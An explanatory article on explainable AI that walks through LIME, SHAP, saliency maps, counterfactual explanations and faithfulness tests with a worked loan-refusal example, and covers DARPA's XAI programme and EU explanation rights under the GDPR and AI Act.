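# Explainable AI: its aims, what makes an explanation good, and whether good explanations mean reliable models

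## How explainable AI works: the problem and the main methods

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from patterns in data, not from rules written by a programmer. Lenders use such models to score credit, doctors to help with diagnosis, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Many of these models give an output without a reason. XAI researchers develop methods that supply reasons, but they disagree about what makes a reason good.

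Suppose a loan applicant earns £30,000 a year and owes £12,000. The lender's model takes in the facts on her form and returns an approval score between 0 and 1. The lender requires a score of at least 0.85, and she scores 0.80, so it turns her down. She and the loan officer can both see the inputs and the score, but neither can follow how the model got from one to the other, which makes it a black-box model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) counts a model as a black box if its calculation is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret.

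Even a small model can be too complex for a person to understand. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a very small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student. The network had 40 internal units and 941 weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Seeing all 941 weights would not help a student understand why their predicted grade was low.

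### From expert systems to neural networks

Early AI programs did not have this problem, or had it in a milder form. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the XAI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, begins its history with the expert systems of the 1970s, which applied if-then rules that came from human specialists. MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections and antibiotics, could answer a question about its advice by citing the rules behind it. The rules had started out as experts' statements, so they were fairly easy to turn back into English. When XPLAIN, a later medical program, requested a blood test result, the user could type "Why?" and the program would reply with the goal that the test served.

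MYCIN could cite a rule without being able to justify it. One of its rules was that if a patient has an infection and lives in the San Joaquin Valley, the infection may be fungal, but the program contained nothing about why living there should matter. Doctors cared about such explanations. In a ranking of 15 desirable abilities for diagnostic programs, which Moore and Swartout reported in 1988, explaining decisions to physicians came first and never making a wrong diagnosis came fourteenth. MYCIN also had practical problems, since a consultation took 20 minutes and the wards had no terminals. From the mid-1980s, a second generation of systems was designed to fit explanations to the user's knowledge and goals. Then expert systems fell out of favour, and research on explaining them declined too. Mueller and colleagues call the two decades from the early 1990s the "Explainability Winter".

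Neural networks revived interest in explanation. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit combines the numbers it receives according to its weights, and training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the examples. Nobody writes rules for the network, so there is no rule to cite when explaining an output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces efforts to look inside such networks back to at least the 1980s. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus showed that the early layers of an image-recognition network responded to edges and the deeper layers to more complex patterns. By then deep networks, those with many layers, were moving into practical use. People who used the outputs could not defend them, and developers often did not understand their own systems. Work on explanation picked up in the mid-2010s and grew quickly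 after 2016. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all date from 2016 and 2017, when European lawyers were arguing over whether the EU's new data protection law gave people a right to an explanation.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

A lender that wants reasons for its model's decisions can either use only models that people can read, or keep its current model and analyze it afterwards. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes these two options for machine learning in general.

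An interpretable model has a decision rule that people can follow directly. The lender might use a short scoring table that gives two points for an income above £25,000, one point for a debt below £5,000, and two points for five years without a missed payment. It would grant a loan at four points or more. The applicant can add up her own score and see where she fell short. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) says that the "best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", so no separate explanation is necessary.

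A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied after training, that leaves the black-box model unchanged. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, treats the distinction between post-hoc explanations and inherently interpretable models as the main dividing line in the field. Researchers use the terms "interpretability" and "explainability" loosely, however. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use them interchangeably, while Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reserve "interpretability" for a property of the model itself.

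Post-hoc methods differ in scope and form. A local explanation covers one output, such as a decision to reject a particular applicant, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole class of inputs. Feature attribution methods, such as LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, score each part of the input for its importance to the output. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output.

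### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME is designed to work on any classifier, since it uses only the model's outputs. A model that is very complicated overall may still be close to a straight line near a single case, much as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight.

LIME starts by describing the case in terms a person can read, such as the words in a text, patches of similar pixels in an image, or the entries on a loan form. It then makes many altered copies with some of these parts missing, for example by deleting words or turning image patches grey. The black box scores every copy. LIME fits a simple model to these scores, giving more weight to copies that more closely resemble the original. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation.

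In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box and π is the measure of closeness. L is the error of g as an imitation of f near the case: take the difference between the two outputs on each copy, square it, multiply by the copy's weight and add up. Ω is a penalty on the complexity of g. Without Ω the best imitation might involve hundreds of features, which nobody could take in. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models for g and set a cap on how many features may have a coefficient other than zero.

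The loan case is small enough to do by hand. Suppose the model uses only income and debt, and that when a fact is missing the score is an average over the values that other applicants have. There are then four copies to score:

| Facts supplied | Approval score | Closeness weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 | ¼ |
| Income only | 0.50 | ½ |
| Debt only | 0.40 | ½ |
| Both | 0.80 | 1 |

The weights here halve with each missing fact. This choice is arbitrary, and different weights would give somewhat different coefficients. The best-fitting linear model starts at 0.21 and adds 0.33 for income and 0.23 for debt. For the applicant's actual form it gives 0.78 after rounding, close to the true score of 0.80. No linear model could match all four scores, because the two facts together raise the score by more than the sum of what each adds alone.

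Real cases have many more features and too many altered copies to list, so LIME samples the copies at random. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain one output of a model made up of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop of the time. Explaining one output of a large image network took about ten minutes.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among players who had contributed unequally. A player's contribution depends on who else is already playing, so Shapley's method adds the players one at a time, records how much the total rises as each one joins, and averages each player's increases over every possible order of joining. When the method is used for feature attribution, the features are the players and the model's output is the total.

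Take the same four scores. The model's output is 0.30 with neither fact, 0.50 with income, 0.40 with debt and 0.80 with both. Two facts can arrive in two orders:

| Order of arrival | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Debt, then income | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Income gets 0.30 and debt gets 0.20, which add up to the 0.50 rise from the starting value of 0.30 to the applicant's score of 0.80. Both numbers are positive even though the lender refused the loan, because the calculation divides up only this rise. It does not include the gap between the score and the cut-off of 0.85.

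For any number of features, the value φᵢ of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where M is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of the set. The second bracket is what feature i adds when the features in S are already there. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before i.

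Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a common framework for explanation methods. They noticed that six existing methods, including LIME, all produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus a number for each feature. They then proved that Shapley's method is the only one of this form that has three properties. The starting value and the feature numbers must add up to the model's output (local accuracy). A feature that is missing from the input must get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its number must not fall (consistency).

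SHAP starts from the model's average output, which is what one would predict for an applicant without knowing any facts about them. Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because the number of feature sets doubles with each new feature and passes a billion at 30. Lundberg and Lee therefore offer approximations. The best known, Kernel SHAP, runs a LIME-style regression with weights they derived from Shapley's formula. It puts infinite weight on the copy with no facts and the copy with all of them, which forces the linear model through both points. In the loan case, this changes LIME's coefficients from 0.33 and 0.23 to exactly 0.30 and 0.20.

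Whoever uses the method still has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. Most models cannot run with the income left blank, so a value has to be filled in. Sarpong and Commey describe two common ways to do this. One is to keep the applicant's debt of £12,000, fill in the incomes of all other applicants in turn, and average the scores. The other is to average only over applicants who also owe about £12,000, whose incomes may be unusual. The two approaches agree when income and debt are statistically independent. Otherwise they lead to different Shapley values for the same applicant and model.

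### Saliency maps

For images, the most direct attribution method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with the case where the score for "dog" is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network's score isn't a weighted sum, but near any particular image a weighted sum approximates it, with the gradients of the score with respect to the pixels as the weights.

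To make a saliency map, one runs an image through the network, picks a class, and computes the gradient of that class's score with respect to each pixel. This is very quick because it takes a single backward pass, the same operation that training uses. The map shows the size of each gradient and ignores its sign. For a colour pixel, which has one value per channel, it keeps the largest of the three. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the class score most. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, and used the maps to locate objects in pictures although their network had learned only from image-level class labels.

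Pixel-level maps tend to look speckled. Grad-CAM, a popular related method, works at a coarser scale, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the steps. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, produces feature maps, low-resolution grids that each respond to some pattern in the picture. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each map in a late layer and averages it over the grid to get one importance weight per map. It then takes the weighted sum of the maps and keeps only the positive part. The result is a smooth heatmap that one can enlarge and lay over the original picture.

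Loan models also have gradients, provided the model is smooth. The gradient for income is the rise in the score per extra pound, for small changes around the applicant's present £30,000. SHAP instead compares the applicant's income with other people's incomes.

### Counterfactual explanations

None of these numbers would give the applicant a target to aim for. Wachter and colleagues proposed a different kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation. In their example, a lender refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, but would have granted it if her income had been £45,000. Such an explanation describes how the output depends on facts outside the model, without trying to describe how the model works internally.

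Plenty of changes would reverse a refusal, including absurd ones such as an income of ten million pounds. So the method looks for the smallest change that is enough, an idea it borrows from philosophers' talk of the "closest possible world". In training, one holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights of the model. Here one holds the weights fixed and adjusts the example. The search looks for a new input x′ that makes

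λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible, where x is the real application, y′ is the score one wants (0.85 for the loan) and d is the distance between the two applications. The first term punishes a miss on the score and the second punishes large changes. The search raises λ step by step until the score comes close enough to the target.

The result depends a good deal on d, which needs a scale for each feature because a change of one pound in income is not the same size as a change of one missed payment. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then adding up the results. This measure also favours changing only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

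Wachter and colleagues tried the search on a model that predicts law students' grades, looking for what would have to be different for a student to get an average predicted grade. With a plain squared distance, the search gave some students a race of 0.3 or −0.3, although the data allowed only 0 for white and 1 for black. They fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer answer. With the better distance, the answer for one student was to lower the entrance-exam score from 39.0 to 34.0. For another, it was to raise the score from 28.0 to 33.5 and change race from black to white, which showed that the model's output depended on race. Starting the search from different points can also produce several counterfactuals for one person, and Wachter and colleagues think a varied set will often be more useful than the single closest one. A loan applicant, for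 example, may find it easier to pay off a debt than to get a raise.

### Concepts and internal parts

People rarely think in pixels, so Kim and colleagues developed TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which tests whether a concept such as "striped" affects a network's predictions. The user collects perhaps 30 pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then runs both sets through the network. At a chosen layer, each picture produces a list of numbers, its activations. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations, and the direction from "random" to "striped" is the concept vector. The method then shifts the activations of each zebra picture slightly in that direction and checks whether the network's zebra score goes up. If it goes up for 90 out of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9. Even a random collection of pictures would produce a vector,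 so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures and discard concepts whose scores are inconsistent. The result is a global explanation, meaning that it applies to zebras in general.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to find the computation that leads from a model's inputs to its output, whereas LIME and SHAP identify which inputs matter. Its researchers study neurons, layers, attention heads (parts of a language model that pass information between words) and circuits (groups of parts that carry out a computation together). *Unboxing the Black Box* compares the work to reverse engineering. According to Barez and colleagues, the analysis must examine the model's internal parts and intervene on them, for example by switching one off, to find out what effects they have.

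### Faithfulness, plausibility, reliability and trust

Suppose the lender tells the applicant in writing that her debt is too high for her income. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. If the model relied mainly on her postcode, the explanation about debt is plausible but unfaithful, while a true explanation about the postcode might strike everyone as bizarre. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a second program that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. It is trained to produce explanations that sound right, which doesn't guarantee that they match the first program's calculation. Terminology varies a great deal between authors, but "fidelity" and "descriptive accuracy" usually mean something close to faithfulness, and "persuasiveness"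 something close to plausibility.

Reliability is a property of the model, not of its explanation. A reliable model keeps giving correct outputs, including on out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source or mix than the training data. For example, a loan model trained on applications from an economic boom receives such data in a recession. Spurious signals are a common threat to reliability. These are input features that predict the answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model can score very well on data like that and still be useless for new patients. A perfectly faithful explanation would accurately describe how such a model reaches its outputs, but the model would still be unreliable.

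Trust is a third matter, and it is an attitude of the person using the model. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) discuss a loan officer who uses a credit-scoring model and runs a risk, since a borrower may default if the score is wrong. The officer trusts the model when they accept that risk, believing that the model will do a particular job, which the paper calls a contract. The job might be to predict defaults correctly or to treat applicants of different races alike, and an officer may trust a model with one and not the other. Trustworthiness is the model's actual ability to do the job, and trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) likewise holds that a system's trustworthiness influences people's trust but does not determine it.

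Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring the officer's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring the trust again. If the officer trusts the model because of its attractive interface, that trust will not change when a worse model is put behind the same interface. Distrust can be warranted in the same way. An officer who distrusts a model because it cannot do its job is better placed to override it, and the researchers regard this as a result that developers should want.

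## What explainable AI is meant to achieve

The loan officer, the lender's developers, the applicant and a regulator might all ask for an explanation of the same refusal, but they would use it differently. The officer has to decide whether to follow the model. XAI researchers want the officer's trust to be appropriate, so that the officer follows the model when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong.

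Developers want explanations for debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset that included patients' ID numbers. If an explanation had listed the ID number among the features that most influenced the model's prediction, the developers could have removed it and retrained the model.

Scientists hope to learn about the world from explanations of their models. If a model predicts a disease well, a medical researcher may want to know which measurements it relies on, since one of them could point to a cause. But the explanation describes the model, so it is only indirect evidence about the disease. The researcher would learn nothing about the disease from a model that relied on patients' ID numbers.

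The applicant mainly wants the loan, so she needs advice on how to get a different decision. Counterfactual explanations suit this aim, but Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a counterfactual can match the model perfectly and still be no help if it requires someone to change their age or race.

The last aim is accountability. Mueller and colleagues describe managers who could justify a simple statistical model to executives, shareholders and regulators but can't justify a deep network. People affected by a model's decisions want a justification too. Mueller and colleagues cite four obstacles that the computer scientist Ed Felten listed in 2017. The owner may keep the algorithm secret. It may be too complex for a layperson to understand. It may use defensible information and still reach unreasonable or discriminatory decisions. Or people may understand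 how it works but want to know whether it is consistent with the law or morality. Mueller and colleagues see complexity as the obstacle that XAI might help with. A list of feature scores would do little to overcome secrecy, and it wouldn't show that a decision was just.

### DARPA's programme and its theory of explanation

DARPA built its XAI programme around appropriate trust. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), sought new machine-learning and explanation techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. According to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), the agency formulated the programme in 2015. It invited proposals in August 2016, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021.

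DARPA had in mind end users who depended on a system's output for their work. One example was an intelligence analyst whose software flags suspicious activity and often raises false alarms. Another was a test operator who must decide whether an autonomous vehicle is fit for a mission that its designers did not foresee. At a minimum, the system had to explain single decisions. Users were also supposed to learn its strengths and weaknesses, predict how it would behave, and perhaps correct its mistakes, although DARPA thought most machine-learning techniques of the time did not allow such correction.

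The agency assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, with deep networks the most accurate and least explainable models and decision trees roughly the reverse. It therefore wanted a range of approaches: deep networks that learn more explainable features, interpretable models, and methods such as LIME that treat the model as a black box.

Eleven teams built explainable systems. A twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology and worked out how explanations were supposed to help. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), written by members of this team, sets out a causal chain. A good and satisfying explanation gives users a better mental model, or understanding, of how the AI system works, which then lets them perform well with the system and trust it appropriately.

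Suppose the loan officer learns from explanations that the model uses only last year's income. The officer can override a refusal when an applicant has just had a large pay rise, and follow the model in ordinary cases. They thus make fewer mistakes and rely on the model about as much as is warranted.

Hoffman and colleagues present the chain as a hypothesis, and it could fail at any step. The officer might misread a clear explanation, or understand the model well and still be too busy to override it. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), one of the developer teams, reported in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that people form "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and that these are often hard to dislodge.

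Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe how the evaluators, from the US Naval Research Laboratory, planned to test the systems. They had a measure for each step of the chain, and one for the model itself:

| Measure | What the evaluators would look at |
|---|---|
| Model performance | Accuracy, compared with the best models that offer no explanation |
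| Explanation goodness | Features of the explanation, judged against set criteria |
| User satisfaction | Users' ratings of how complete, useful and accurate the explanation is |
| Mental model | Whether users can predict what the system will do in new situations |
| Task performance | How well users do the job that the system is meant to support |
| Appropriate trust and reliance | Whether users know when to trust the system and when not to |

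The experiments would have four conditions. One group of users would get the explainable system with its explanations, a second would get the same system with the explanations switched off, and a third would get only partial explanations. A control group would use a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations. Because the first two groups would use the same model, comparing them would isolate the effect of the explanations. The control group would show whether making the model explainable reduced its accuracy. Gunning and Aha hold that only experiments with people can show whether an explanation works, though they concede that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient.

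Satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure and probably the easiest to misread. Hoffman and colleagues define it as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. To check their questionnaire, they asked eight volunteers to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. Experts had written the good explanations, and the researchers wrote the bad ones, which were thin, included irrelevant details and got some facts wrong. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00, but with so few raters, even this large difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The questionnaire can apparently distinguish good explanations from sloppy ones, but the volunteers did not rate a polished explanation that misdescribes the system, which is a harder case.

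Nothing in the table directly compares an explanation with what the model computes. The evaluators could detect an unfaithful explanation only indirectly, for instance if it led users to make wrong predictions about the system.

### What practitioners use explanations for

Moshkovitz and colleagues, who also reviewed 617 research papers on the subject, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanations. They asked each person about a recent project and what its explanations were for, and allowed more than one answer:

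| Goal of the explanations | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Understanding patterns in data | 58.8% |
| Enhancing trust | 58.8% |
| Debugging and improving the model | 52.9% |
| Complying with regulations | 8.8% |

The 8.8% is three of the 34 respondents. Since 70.6% of respondents worked in universities, the figure is weak evidence of how often banks or hospitals produce explanations for legal reasons.

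The survey's second goal, "enhancing trust", differs from DARPA's goal of appropriate trust, which can mean trusting a model less if it is bad. Aiming to enhance trust assumes from the start that trust should increase.

Many respondents had no good way to tell whether their explanations were right. In all, 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same share had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. The most common check, also at 44.1%, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, which mainly tests whether it is plausible. If a model has learned something wrong, a faithful explanation should conflict with what experts believe, so a developer who discards conflicting explanations will discard the ones that reveal the fault. A further 23.5% had not checked correctness at all, and most of them assumed the explanations were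 correct because they matched expectations. Only 11.8% had run a user study.

Even so, 76.5% reported that the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. They may well be right, since even a rough explanation can give a developer a hint to test by other means. But Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer the survey, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

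### Legal rights to an explanation

In Europe, accountability is partly a legal requirement. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It also entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed over whether this meant how the system works in general or the reasons for one decision, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in its preamble, which isn't binding.

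The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025. A phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their data into a credit assessment, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested it might be enough to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

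The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan among the high-risk uses. One reason it gives for regulating them is that it is hard to tell whether a system treated someone unfairly if nobody can find out why it made a decision.

Three articles of the Act are relevant to explanation. Suppose a software company sells the loan model to the lender. Article 13 requires the company to make the system transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output and use it properly, and to supply instructions that help the lender do so. Article 14 requires the company to design the system so that people can oversee it. The loan officer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. This requirement is close to DARPA's aim of appropriate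 trust.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* lets an applicant demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the lender if such a decision seriously affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not specify a method or how closely the explanation must match the model's calculation.

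Most of this is not yet in effect. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14.

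Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amended Article 113, which sets the dates, does not list it among the postponed provisions. So the applicant's right seems to have formally taken effect in August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed until December 2027. It is unclear whether she could enforce the right before then. The GDPR already applies if the decision was in substance automated.

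### How the aims conflict

An explanation that serves one of these aims can work against another, even when everything in it is true. Suppose the loan model has a third input, the branch where the applicant applied. A careless manager at her branch once approved many bad loans, so in the training data the branch predicts default. The manager has since left, which makes the branch a spurious signal. The model's starting value is 0.30, and the Shapley values for her application are:

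| Feature | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Income | +0.34 |
| Debt | +0.22 |
| Branch | −0.06 |

These add up to her score of 0.80, below the 0.85 she needs. At any other branch, the same form would have scored 0.86 and she would have got the loan.

If the lender's software displays only the two largest contributions, the loan officer will see income and debt. Both are sensible factors for a lender to consider and both numbers are correct, so the officer will probably trust the model more after seeing them. The developers need the third and smallest number, because only that one reveals the fault. Showing it to the officer would justifiably lower the officer's trust. A lender that judged explanations by how much they raised trust would choose the shorter display.

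The best advice for the applicant is to apply at another branch, which she can do easily. The lender might prefer to tell her that a higher income would have been enough. That is also true, but it would take her much longer to act on, and it hides the branch's effect on the decision. A regulator checking whether the lender treats people fairly would need to know about that effect, and would also need figures for many applicants, since one explanation cannot show how often this happens. For a researcher studying why people default, the branch number is misleading because it reflects a former manager's habits rather than anything about the borrowers.

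### The three links

The aims of explainable AI depend on three links. One connects the explanation to the model, and it holds if the explanation is faithful. Without it, developers cannot debug the model or give a regulator an honest answer.

The link from explanation to user holds if people understand the explanation and make better decisions because of it. DARPA's causal chain is mainly about this link. A list of 200 feature scores could be faithful to the model and still not help a loan officer who has four minutes for each application.

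A good explanation doesn't guarantee that a model is reliable. A loan model could fail in a recession even if it doesn't use the bank branch as an input and the loan officer fully understands a faithful explanation of it. People assume that good explanations and reliability go together whenever they conclude from a few sensible explanations that a model is ready for use.

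## The view that a good explanation is faithful to the model

Many machine-learning researchers think that an explanation must be faithful to the model before its other qualities matter. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should check faithfulness first. The check is purely technical, needs no users, and helps developers find the source of any later problem.

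Suppose again that the lender's model relied mainly on the applicant's postcode, but the explanation she was given was her debt. Developers who want to fix the model will look for errors in the debt data and leave the postcode in. An auditor checking for racial discrimination will see nothing wrong, even if the postcode is standing in for race. The applicant may spend two years paying off her debt, apply again and get the same answer. Without an explanation, all of them would at least have known that they didn't know the reason for the decision.

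US credit law relies on similar reasoning. A lender that refuses someone credit must state its principal reasons, and the CFPB, the consumer finance regulator, says in its guidance that these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace the duty to 1976, when Congress hoped that having to give reasons would make lenders less likely to discriminate. The duty can only have that effect if lenders give their real reasons.

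Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A bizarre explanation might at least make the judge suspicious.

They also think that people should not be the ones to grade faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. Nor do they accept better decisions by users as evidence of it. Imagine software that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to rely on the model when the highlights look sensible, and they would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. So an explanation could do well in experiments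 like DARPA's and still misdescribe the model. (Whether faithful explanations help users is a separate question.)

### Deletion and insertion tests

If an explanation correctly identifies the parts of an input that matter most, removing those parts should change the output a lot. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) used this idea to test heatmaps, by altering the most highlighted regions of an image first and measuring how fast the network's performance falls. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed the two versions that became most popular. The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance and tracks the network's probability for its original answer. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order.

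Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.90 that a picture shows a cow. The picture has three parts: cow, grass and sky. With only the grass visible the probability is 0.70, with only the cow it is 0.40, and with neither it is 0.10. The sky makes no difference. One explanation ranks the cow first, then the grass, then the sky. Another puts the grass first and the cow second.

| Parts removed or added | Deletion, cow first | Deletion, grass first | Insertion, cow first | Insertion, grass first |
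|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Area under the curve | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The area under the curve is roughly the average probability over the course of the test. A good explanation has a small area for deletion, since the probability drops early, and a large one for insertion. The grass-first explanation scores better on both tests, as it should, because this network relies more on the grass than on the cow.

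Researchers often graded heatmaps by whether the highlighted area fell inside a box that a person had drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues object that this test gives a correct explanation a low score whenever the network uses the background, for example when it recognises a car partly by the road.

### Inputs the model has never met

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, pointed out that the score might drop because the network has never seen a photograph with a grey hole in it, and not because the missing pixels mattered. Removing pixels can also create false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues mention that the network may mistake an oval patch on a plain background for a balloon. They therefore start the insertion test from a blurred image, which has fewer sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good network can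 often fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings.

The results of the deletion test depend heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the test on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 images. They tried replacements such as noise, a single colour and local averages, and the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. Insertion rankings were steadier, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training distribution.

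The problem arises even for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, while adding random noise to it changes the output in proportion to the weight alone. Picard and colleagues proved that the deletion test therefore favours different attribution methods in the two cases, so researchers could pick the replacement that makes their own method look best.

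One reply is to look for a better replacement for the deleted pixels, one that removes information without making the image too strange. None of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tried did both well. They got a better compromise by generating images designed to produce zeros in the network's second-to-last layer and using those as the replacement. Another option is to retrain the network on images with the pixels already missing, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar. But the explanation was of the original network, not the retrained one. For now, a deletion result deserves much more weight if it holds for several different replacements.

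### Axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experimental test that reliably distinguished a bad explanation from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the data. Instead, they proposed rules, which they called axioms, that any feature attribution method should obey, and designed Integrated Gradients to obey them.

Their method compares the input with a baseline, a neutral input such as a black image. Under the first axiom, sensitivity, if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients break this rule. For example, a model with one input x might have an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, x is responsible for the whole rise in the output. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so the gradient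 there is zero and a saliency map would give x no importance.

Integrated Gradients avoids this by collecting the gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so it averages ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

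The other axioms are:

- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same explanations.
- **Completeness:** the scores must add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline.
- **Sensitivity (b):** a feature that the model's output never depends on must get zero.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores must be the same weighted sum of theirs.
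- **Symmetry:** two features that play identical roles and have identical values must get equal scores.

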